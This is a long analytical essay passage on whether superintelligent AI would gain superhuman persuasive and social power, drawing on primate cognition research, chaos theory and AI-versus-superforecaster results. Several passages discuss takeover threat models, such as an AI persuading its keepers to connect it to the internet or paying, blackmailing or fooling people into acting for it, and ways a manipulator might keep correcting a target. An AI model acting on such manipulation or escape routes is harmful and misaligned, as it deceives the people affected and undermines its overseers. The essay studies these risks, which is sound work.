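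He has a biological reason for thinking people differ little from one another. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene. If the genes are independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has the complete adaptation, so natural selection can do little to spread it. Complex mental machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of its parts. People therefore share the machinery and differ in minor adjustments to it, while a chimpanzee lacks some of the machinery.

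Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* answers people who imagine AI as a nerd, brilliant at technology but clueless about people. He grants that persuasion differs from proving theorems, but says it is still a skill. Some "charming sociopaths" win friends and followers although they lack normal emotions, so a machine might not need feelings to do the same. Hitler used oratory and an understanding of his listeners' prejudices to gain power over a continent, and Alexander treats him as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. But Hitler also had a party, a private army and a country in economic crisis, which weakens the example. Many orators of comparable skill have had little effect on history.

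In his 2014 book, Bostrom traces the picture of AI as a nerd to the computers of the time, which were good at calculation and oblivious to social context, and to the people who work with computers, who have a similar reputation. He allows that an early self-improving AI might fit this picture, since it would need programming and mathematics most. But, like Chalmers, he thinks an AI good enough at AI research could build whatever other abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen.

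Bostrom thinks six "superpowers" would matter to an AI trying to gain control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation includes rhetoric and modelling people's psychology. An AI could use it to recruit supporters, to talk its keepers into connecting it to the internet, or to persuade a government to adopt a policy. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. By that standard, an AI would have to do better than all the world's political parties, advertising agencies and intelligence services working together, not just out-argue any single barrister.

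Bostrom also suggests that the comparison with chimpanzees may understate the gap. Given machines' advantages in speed and size, he thinks a superintelligence might be smart compared with us in the way an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

Premise 3 is the hardest of the three to deny, but it does not imply that a machine would acquire social skill as easily as a child does. Yudkowsky's own chapter gives a reason to doubt this. People predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. A machine with a very different design would get wrong answers by this method, so it would have to learn about people by observing them, as a beekeeper learns about bees. Large language models learn this way, from an enormous record of what people have written to and about one another, and this may turn out to be a good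 substitute for having a similar brain.

### Apes and small children take the same tests

Premise 1 combines two ideas, that humans have far greater social ability than chimpanzees and that they have it because they are more intelligent in general. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment designed to separate them.

Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with people. The tests took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days.

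Ten tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the participant had to keep track of a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it. Others involved judging which of two quantities was larger or using a stick to reach a reward. The six social tasks included using the experimenter's communicative cues to find a reward, following her gaze, learning a solution by watching a demonstration, and working out what someone had tried and failed to do.

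| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | About 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues warn that the percentages mean little, because participants could get some tasks right half the time by guessing, but not others. The comparison between species is more informative. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, children did better than both ape species at five of the six. By the researchers' measure of effect size, species accounted for 14% of the variation in physical scores and 72% of the variation in social scores.

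The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical half of the tests and far better on the social half. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much in both. The similar physical scores agree with other evidence that apes and people start with much the same grasp of objects. In a review of primate research, Seed and Tomasello (2010) report that all primates do well on tests of whether they understand that a hidden object continues to exist where they last saw it.

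Some features of the experiment favoured the children and could account for part of the gap in social scores. A human experimenter tested everyone, so the apes had to read a member of another species, though the sanctuary apes were used to people. The children had been using language for about a year. Several of the social tasks also depended on a helpful stranger giving hints about food, which happens often to children but rarely to chimpanzees.

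The experiment supports the chimpanzee argument by showing that a large gap in social skill is possible, even between two species that are equally good at tasks involving objects. But it also weakens the argument, because it suggests that the gap came from abilities specialized for social life. A machine with more general intelligence than we have would not necessarily have more of those abilities, so anyone who uses the comparison has to explain how the machine would get them.

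### Chimpanzees as deceivers and mind-readers

Chimpanzees look much more skilful when they compete for food. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published from 2000 onwards, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room with food in it. The low-ranking animal, which would normally lose an open contest, tended to go for food that a barrier hid from its rival. In a later version, it also took account of whether the rival had watched the experimenters hide the food. *Chimpanzees Deceive a Human Competitor by Hiding* (2006) describes experiments in which chimpanzees competed with a person who could pull food out of their reach. The chimpanzees preferred to approach along a route that the person could not see.

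These animals acted on what a rival could see or had seen. Tracking a false belief is harder, because the chimpanzee has to expect the rival to act on something the chimpanzee knows is untrue. Children usually pass the standard test at about four. They can then say that a person who left the room will look for a toy where she left it, not where someone has since moved it. Chimpanzees failed the early versions that required them to make a choice.

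In *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes, so the apes didn't have to make a choice. An actor saw something hidden in one place and left, and it moved while he was gone. When he came back, the apes tended to look first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find it. The apes predicted his mistake, though sceptics replied that they might have done so by following a simpler rule, such as that people search where they last saw something.

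Chimpanzees have at least the beginnings of mind-reading and deception, but humans can do far more with these abilities, mainly because they have language. A chimpanzee can hide from a rival, but it cannot tell him that the food is in the next valley, or spread a rumour about him among animals who have never met him. This makes the human advantage look like a few important additions to abilities that both species have, which fits premise 1. It also suggests that the size of the advantage depends on what the additions make possible, which nobody could have inferred from the biology.

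### What the larger brain was for

Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes, and brains use a lot of energy. Herrmann and colleagues describe several explanations for why primates evolved large brains despite this. On the ecological account, primates needed better brains to find seasonal fruit and extract food from difficult places. On the social-brain account, they needed them to compete and cooperate with other members of their group. As the group becomes cleverer, each animal has to be cleverer still to gain an advantage, so selection for intelligence continues.

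The main evidence for the social account is that primate species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, for their size. Herrmann and colleagues note that one cannot tell from such a correlation which skills the extra tissue provides. Alex DeCasien and colleagues later challenged the social account in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017), which compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicts brain size better than social life does.

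Herrmann and colleagues favour a third account, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which extends the social account to explain what is peculiar to humans. Children are born into groups with their own tools, symbols and customs, which they have to learn from other people. Early social skills make this learning possible, and what children learn then gives them most of their other abilities. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

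According to the cultural account, children develop skill with people first, and this skill makes science possible. Writers on AI usually take the two in the opposite order, asking whether a machine that is good at science would also become good with people. A machine can learn physics from a textbook without having to win a teacher's attention, so it might reach a high level in science without the social skills that a human scientist needed to get there.

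Natural selection may have left less room for improvement in social skill than in arithmetic. The social-brain account supports this possibility, and implies that selection improved listeners as well as persuaders, because listeners needed to avoid being fooled. If diet drove the growth of the brain, or if the crucial skills are those for learning from others, selection for persuasion may have been weaker. The evidence does not yet favour one account strongly enough to settle the question.

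### Intelligence and social ability in people

If general intelligence produced social skill, we might expect the most intelligent people to be the best at dealing with others. Psychologists have studied "social intelligence" since about 1920, when Edward Thorndike popularised the term. They still disagree about whether it is a separate ability, general intelligence applied to social situations, or knowledge about social life. Many now study emotional intelligence, which a Macmillan textbook defines as the ability to perceive, understand, manage and use emotions.

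The correlations are positive but small. *Eyes and IQ* (2014), by Crystal Baker and colleagues, combined earlier studies of a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what each person is thinking or feeling. Scores correlated with intelligence at about 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, combined earlier studies of intelligence and leadership and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for samples that covered only part of the range of intelligence.

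A correlation of 0.24 helps very little in identifying socially gifted people. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, would score, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on the eyes test, which is better than roughly three people in four. But measurement error makes the correlations look smaller than they are, since a short test of social ability is an unreliable guide to how someone behaves at a dinner or in a negotiation.

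Yudkowsky replies to this evidence that *g*, psychologists' measure of general intelligence, is a statistical factor extracted from differences between people. He compares it to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Even people with very different IQs share the same mental machinery, which a chimpanzee lacks. Intelligence and social skill could therefore be weakly correlated among people but strongly linked across species.

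The reply seems correct, but if differences among people are a poor guide to differences between kinds of mind, then a strong correlation would not have supported the chimpanzee argument either. A comparison between species is more relevant to the argument. In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected reports of behaviour in dozens of primate species and found that species with more recorded tool use and innovation also tended to have more recorded social learning and deception. This suggests that these abilities have something in common that increased and decreased with all of them, at least during primate evolution.

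In Herrmann's experiment, however, the chimpanzees did clearly better than the orangutans at physical tasks but no better at social ones. Both this result and the earlier evidence could be right if the abilities usually evolve together but can diverge in a particular pair of species. AI developers are not bound by the circumstances that made primate abilities evolve together, so the abilities could diverge even further in a machine.

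### A threshold that we have already crossed

Some critics think humans are far ahead of chimpanzees because our ancestors crossed a threshold, and that there may be no further threshold to cross. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* lists three candidates for this threshold from the literature. Terrence Deacon emphasises the use of symbols, Noam Chomsky emphasises recursion (the capacity to put phrases inside phrases without limit), and Michael Tomasello emphasises the ability to share goals and intentions. Each would have greatly improved human social skill, but a machine could acquire any of them without gaining an advantage over us, because we already have them.

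One version of this objection appeals to universality. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, and can express any thought she is able to have. If human reasoning is universal in this sense, a superintelligence could solve problems faster than people but could not have ideas that people could not, in principle, understand. Chimpanzees, by contrast, will never understand some human ideas, such as a lease, even with patient explanation.

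We have good reason to doubt that universality would protect us. We do not know that our ways of thinking are universal in every respect that matters. Someone who could write every whole number might believe they could write every number until they saw a fraction. An observer of early humans would also have found it hard to tell that their slightly better communication was the start of something different in kind.

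The more important reply is that universality concerns what people could work out eventually, while persuasion usually happens sooner than that. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle find the best move by checking every line of play, but will still lose to Stockfish in a timed game. Similarly, a buyer who would see through a misleading contract after a month of study may sign it today. If the threshold objection is right, a machine could have the advantage in speed that Bostrom describes but not the advantage in quality, and speed alone could still decide a negotiation.

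A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about the analogy, illustrates how much difference speed alone could make. He imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of his days, he would be overwhelmed by all that had happened.

### Power that belongs to groups

In *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes in the same discussion, David Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes their later rise to technologies that built up through culture, with little or no increase in innate intelligence. The dates support part of this. If our species is 200,000 years old, as the discussion supposes, and began farming 12,000 years ago, it spent 94% of its history without agriculture.

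Another commenter draws on *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked the locals' inherited knowledge. He also describes isolated groups that lost complex skills such as boat building because they had become too small to maintain them. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and in certain games where the best strategy is to act unpredictably. On this evidence, a single human brain is much less impressive than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, and most of the human advantage comes from groups preserving what their members learn.

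Chapman probably overstates the case. People had spread across most of the planet long before farming, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out, whereas chimpanzees never left Africa. Even early humans must have been much better than chimpanzees at learning from one another. But learning from others is a social ability, so this supports the cultural account at least as much as the general one.

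This objection limits machines only if they cannot share in human culture, and they evidently can. Language models have already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including manuals of rhetoric, trial transcripts and centuries of love letters. A commenter on the essay doubts that a modern training program would have achieved much in 1950, without an internet to train on. If he is right, present AI depends heavily on human culture, but it does not have to repeat the 200,000 years that humans took to develop it.

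Machines might also accumulate their own culture faster than humans do. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and most of the expertise is lost when she dies, but an AI could copy its expertise within minutes. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect no great power from an isolated machine, however intelligent, but a weaker one when the machine has access to the human record and many copies of itself.

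Human listeners benefit from culture too. A person facing a skilled negotiator can hire a lawyer, consult a friend or rely on a law that gives her two weeks to change her mind. She can draw on other people's knowledge in the same way when she faces a machine. Bostrom takes this into account by requiring that a superpower exceed the combined abilities of civilisation, but an experiment that pits one AI against one isolated listener leaves it out.

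### One pair of species

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the analogy rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than lions and leopards but don't control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The author knows of no general pattern of more intelligent animals dominating their neighbours, though he describes the essay as underinformed musings. He concludes that something about humans is different in kind from other animals, and that we don't know whether a machine would differ from us in the same way.

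*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, makes a related point. Bostrom credits human power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. But a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation of a supercomputer to us to be like that of a man to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but mice live much as they would without elephants.

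These examples show that greater intelligence does not reliably bring power. They are weaker evidence about social skill, because a chimpanzee has no way of negotiating with a leopard. Their contest is physical, and intelligence may have been of little use in it until someone could make a weapon. Similarly, Davis's elephant has nothing to gain from influencing mice and does not try to.

A commenter on the essay raises a difficulty that does apply to social life. Many dealings between people are like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but both die if neither swerves. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel beats a rational opponent, whose best option is then to swerve. He wins by having fewer choices, which takes no great intelligence. People who discuss superintelligence often have chess in mind instead, where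 one side's gain is the other's loss and the better player wins.

In bargaining, the equivalent is a union whose members have already voted to reject anything below a certain wage. A superhuman negotiator could not talk the union's representative into accepting less, because he has no authority to accept. It could still look for terms the members had not thought of or, if it acted early enough, try to persuade them before the vote. Skill therefore matters most before people commit, so an opponent who knows he is outclassed has a good reason to commit early.

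### Influence without fences

Humans control chimpanzees with fences, tranquilliser darts and guns. This control is the clearest sign of our superiority over them, but it involves almost no persuasion, which may be the most serious problem with applying the analogy to social skill.

People do influence animals by other means. Hunters use bait and decoys, and trainers reward an animal step by step until it does something it would never have done on its own. These methods work across a wide gap in intelligence because they bypass the animal's judgement, so the analogy is perhaps more of a reason to worry about manipulation than about persuasion. But even these methods have limits, and keepers who have worked with chimpanzees for decades still put strong barriers between themselves and the adults.

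Human force also depends on human social skill. A zoo needs people to fund it, design it and turn up for work, and most of them have never met. Alexander uses this point to answer another objection, that a lone human among lions would soon be dead. He argues that a superintelligence, unlike that human, would have our whole civilisation to manipulate, and could get people to supply the tools it lacked. It might not need superhuman skill to do this. In a takeover scenario devised by Yudkowsky and discussed by Bostrom, an AI needs at least one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into following simple instructions, and ordinary swindlers find such people every day.

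A better comparison may be how well each species influences its own kind. A male chimpanzee who wants to rise in rank can win a few allies by grooming and supporting them in person. A human politician can win over millions of people he will never meet, and can still do so through a book after his death. By this measure, humans have an enormous advantage in social skill itself.

But the measure combines the speaker's abilities with the audience's. A human orator succeeds partly because his listeners understand language, remember promises and can imagine a distant future. They also have human defences, such as suspicion and the habit of asking around. Speakers and listeners became more capable together. If an AI became more capable while its listeners stayed the same, they would get no better at following an argument or detecting a trick. We cannot predict what would happen then by comparing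 how well humans influence each other with how well chimpanzees do.

An AI would share a language with us, whereas we do not share one with chimpanzees. It could present any argument to us that a human could understand. But it would gain nothing by offering arguments beyond our understanding, because a listener who cannot follow an argument has no reason to be persuaded by it. A superintelligence would have to put whatever it knew about us into words that a person could understand. Its advantage would lie mostly in choosing those words, and perhaps in choosing whom to approach and when.

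A parent and a two-year-old are the nearest everyday example of a wide gap in every part of social skill. The parent speaks the child's language, knows her better than anyone, and can predict, distract and deceive her with little effort. The parent usually prevails, yet a determined two-year-old can refuse to put on her shoes for half an hour despite reasons, bribes and an invented race to the door. If persuasion fails, the parent can still use physical strength and carry her to the car.

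## How far people and events can be predicted

If the parent of the two-year-old had known that the red boots would work, she might have offered them first and got the shoes on at once. Much of social power comes from this kind of knowledge, because someone who can foresee how people will react can choose what to say and do accordingly.

Suppose a fundraiser has two letters, one about the children a charity helps and one about tax relief on donations. Half the people on her list would give only if they got the first letter, and the other half only if they got the second. If she picks a letter at random for each person, half of them give. If she guesses the right letter seven times in ten, 70% give, and if she always guesses it, everyone does. But she can't improve her guesses if people's reactions depend on their mood when the post arrives, which she can't know in advance. However intelligent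 a machine became, it would face the same limit wherever better predictions were impossible.

### Laplace's demon and the prediction horizon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment, and could do the necessary calculations. It would know the future with the same certainty as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. No real mind could know so much, but if a mind can approach the demon's abilities by degrees, every increase in intelligence should improve its predictions.

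Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, that a superintelligence often could not predict what will happen, even if only physical law limited it. Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially.

If δ is the error in measuring such a system now, the error after a time *t* is roughly δe^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon, the time for which forecasts remain useful:

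*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 1/λ is the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. Better measurement makes δ smaller, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. A measurement a million times more precise extends the horizon by ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8 times 1/λ, however long the horizon was before.

Suppose each bounce in a game of pinball multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five. A forecast is useless once the error exceeds the ball's width, about 27 millimetres. Someone who measures the ball's starting position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces. A machine that measures it to the width of an atom, ten million times as precisely, can predict about twelve. More thought won't take the machine much further, because thermal noise and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limit how small the initial error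 can be.

The weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson report that atmospheric simulations have kept improving at forecasting the next few days, but that beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only the linear gains that Thorstad describes. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because the problem gets exponentially harder, as one would expect from the formula.

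Statistics about a chaotic system can be predictable even when individual events are not. We know how many wet days Leeds usually has in March, for example, although we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next March. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than we do, but add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. Where the statistics are stable, they may be enough for a persuader. A campaign that writes to a million voters has to know what share of them will respond, but it can plan without knowing which ones will.

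### Are people chaotic?

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. Heninger and Johnson say it is unknown whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect a person's behaviour. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely over a long period.

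The step from neurons to behaviour is the weakest part of this argument. A shopkeeper opens at nine every morning whatever her individual neurons are doing, but the exact words she greets her first customer with may well depend on tiny disturbances in her brain. Prediction errors must therefore grow at very different rates for different questions about the same person. Chaos threatens a plan only if the plan depends on the unpredictable details. A plan that needs a minister to say a particular sentence in three months' time has almost no chance of working, but one that needs him to want re-election is more likely to succeed.

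### Steering without long-range prediction

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that influence rarely depends on long-range prediction. An expert pinball player can't foresee the twelfth bounce either, but she watches the ball and keeps it where she can control it. Each look at the ball is a new measurement that brings the error back down to δ, so she only needs the horizon *T* to be longer than the time between corrections.

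In a conversation, those gaps last a few seconds. A salesman who misjudges a customer sees her frown and changes the subject. The writer of a campaign leaflet may not learn of a mistake until the votes are counted. Chaos is therefore a much smaller obstacle to an AI that talks with people than to one that has to settle its whole plan in advance.

Other readers pointed out that feedback has limits too. Control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening. If people's minds are chaotic, someone could escape a manipulator's influence by spending time alone in the countryside. People also correct their own course, and a friend who sees someone every day can undo the influence of an outsider who writes once a month. Nobody can predict the choice of a person who decides by tossing a coin. A manipulator's best response may be to leave behind something that keeps correcting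 the target, such as membership of a group whose members all hold the desired belief.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a human playing against the chess engine Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. They expect that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict what they will do and easier to predict that they will get what they want. Stockfish can also win without knowing its opponent's next move, because it can reach positions that are good whatever the opponent does.

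Chess, however, involves no dice or other source of chance. In backgammon, the dice affect every game, and the best player in the world sometimes loses to a good amateur. More skill would reduce those losses but not eliminate them. A superintelligence could get its way with people as reliably as Stockfish wins at chess only if chance plays little part in how people respond.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

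Social scientists have tried to measure how much chance affects people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Its data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

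The task was to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers then scored the models on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

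On the organisers' measure, a model scored 0 if it did no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 if it was perfect. The best models scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the model had predicted the average. A simple model with four variables, chosen by a researcher who knew the subject, did almost as well as the winners.

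The size of the errors depended mostly on which family the teams were predicting and little on the techniques they used, so very different models tended to go wrong about the same children. This suggests that cleverer analysis of the same data would not have helped much. It is weaker evidence about the abilities of a superintelligence, which would not have to rely on a few surveys taken years apart or wait six years to see what happened.

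### Noise and missing information

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people already forecast nearly as well as is possible. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that much of the error in some tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random. Machines can far surpass people at chess, where human limitations are glaring, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025), they expect the same of mass persuasion. Prospect reports that they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

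The Fragile Families Challenge gives some support to the first half of their view, that the ceiling is low. It doesn't support the second half, because it did not test how well people could predict the same outcomes. Even the support for a low ceiling is qualified, since a forecast can fail for three different reasons. When forecasters measure error by its square, the three add up exactly:

average error = noise + missing information + poor use of information

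Suppose a model uses survey data on a nine-year-old girl to predict her grades at 14, and fails to predict that they will collapse. If the cause was a car accident when she was 14, nobody could have foreseen it when she was nine, and the error is noise. If the cause was a conflict with her stepfather that had begun when she was eight, and no survey covered it, the error comes from missing information. If a survey recorded the conflict but the model gave it no weight, the error comes from the model's poor use of the data.

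More intelligence directly reduces only the last part, which was probably small in the Challenge, since 160 teams with different methods made similar errors. We can't tell from the contest how the rest divides between noise and missing information. The division matters because a forecaster can collect missing information. An AI that talked with the girl every week might hear about her stepfather. It could also find out about the accident a day after it happened, so keeping in touch may let it account for events it couldn't have predicted six years earlier.

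### How to score a forecast

Forecasters of public events face the same three sources of error. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they announced and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

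Even a perfect forecaster would rarely score 0. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%, which scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. This 0.21 is the noise in the question. For real events nobody knows the true chance, so nobody can work out how much of a forecaster's score is noise, and we can only compare forecasters with each other. Scott Alexander makes the related point in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

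Forecasting skill is usually judged against superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that compared them with regular forecasters. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore clearly well short of the limit of what can be predicted, but it is harder to tell whether superforecasters have reached it.

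### AI against the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters and with the public. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Half the questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The organisers generate the other half, called dataset questions, from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

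People were clearly ahead at first. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters beat the best language model. In *ForecastBench* (2025), the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters later led the best models by 0.017, or about a year of progress for the models. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

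In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that the top system came from a company called Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern unusual events and need more judgement.

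The evidence for parity is weaker than it may sound. The institute tested whether Cassi's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, which is little evidence of a difference but doesn't show that the two were equal. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

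Another objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a system could score well by repeating it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the prices they had seen. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results to judge had done worse than the price. None had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest to doing so.

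### Live contests

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared people and AI more directly by giving the same questions to a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots. The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, taken from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research, and from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

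| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it, though four of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. Only good bots can compete with a Pro, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best bots.

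In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The four-month forecasting contest had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

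The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest did not test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches. But the author thinks AI is now close to human performance, mostly because it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. He thinks language models still generally have worse judgement than people, but he also thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe.

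If he is right, AI has caught up mainly because its forecasts are missing less information. AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government or political campaign could afford thousands of predictions about how people will react where it might once have bought one. This would increase its social power even if none of the predictions was better than a superforecaster's.

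### How much room is left

A narrow lead over the best people would show that they had not quite reached the ceiling, but not how far above them it is. An AI that improves gradually must gain a narrow lead before a large one, so we should expect a narrow lead at first whether the ceiling is low or high. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3½ games to 2½, and later programs became far stronger than human champions. If AI forecasters edge ahead of superforecasters and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been nearly right. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, already treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false, but a tie with superforecasters is still compatible with a low ceiling.

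The Brier score puts an upper limit on how much forecasts can improve, because a forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0. In the 2025 results, superforecasters scored 0.096, which was 0.025 better than the public. On those questions, anyone could therefore beat the superforecasters by at most 0.096, about four times their lead over the public. The real limit is smaller, because some of the 0.096 is noise.

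Market prices may also indicate the limit of prediction. If no forecaster can beat them, perhaps they already contain nearly everything that anyone could know. There is some evidence that forecasters can beat them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races with prices on the betting site Polymarket the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Sixteen races on one night are too few to settle much, especially since a national swing can affect them all at once. An AI developer has also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on another betting site, Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in the site's history, and it may have been luck, since a few of the site's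 many users were bound to do very well by chance.

In all these tests, the forecaster does nothing to influence the events. But a persuader needs to know what will happen both if she makes a certain appeal and if she doesn't. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AIs did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

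Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a persuader. People whom a candidate visits may be more likely to vote for him only because he chooses to visit his supporters. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AIs can tell causation from correlation. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can replay an election, but a campaign can send a letter to a randomly chosen half of its list and compare the two halves afterwards.

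## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

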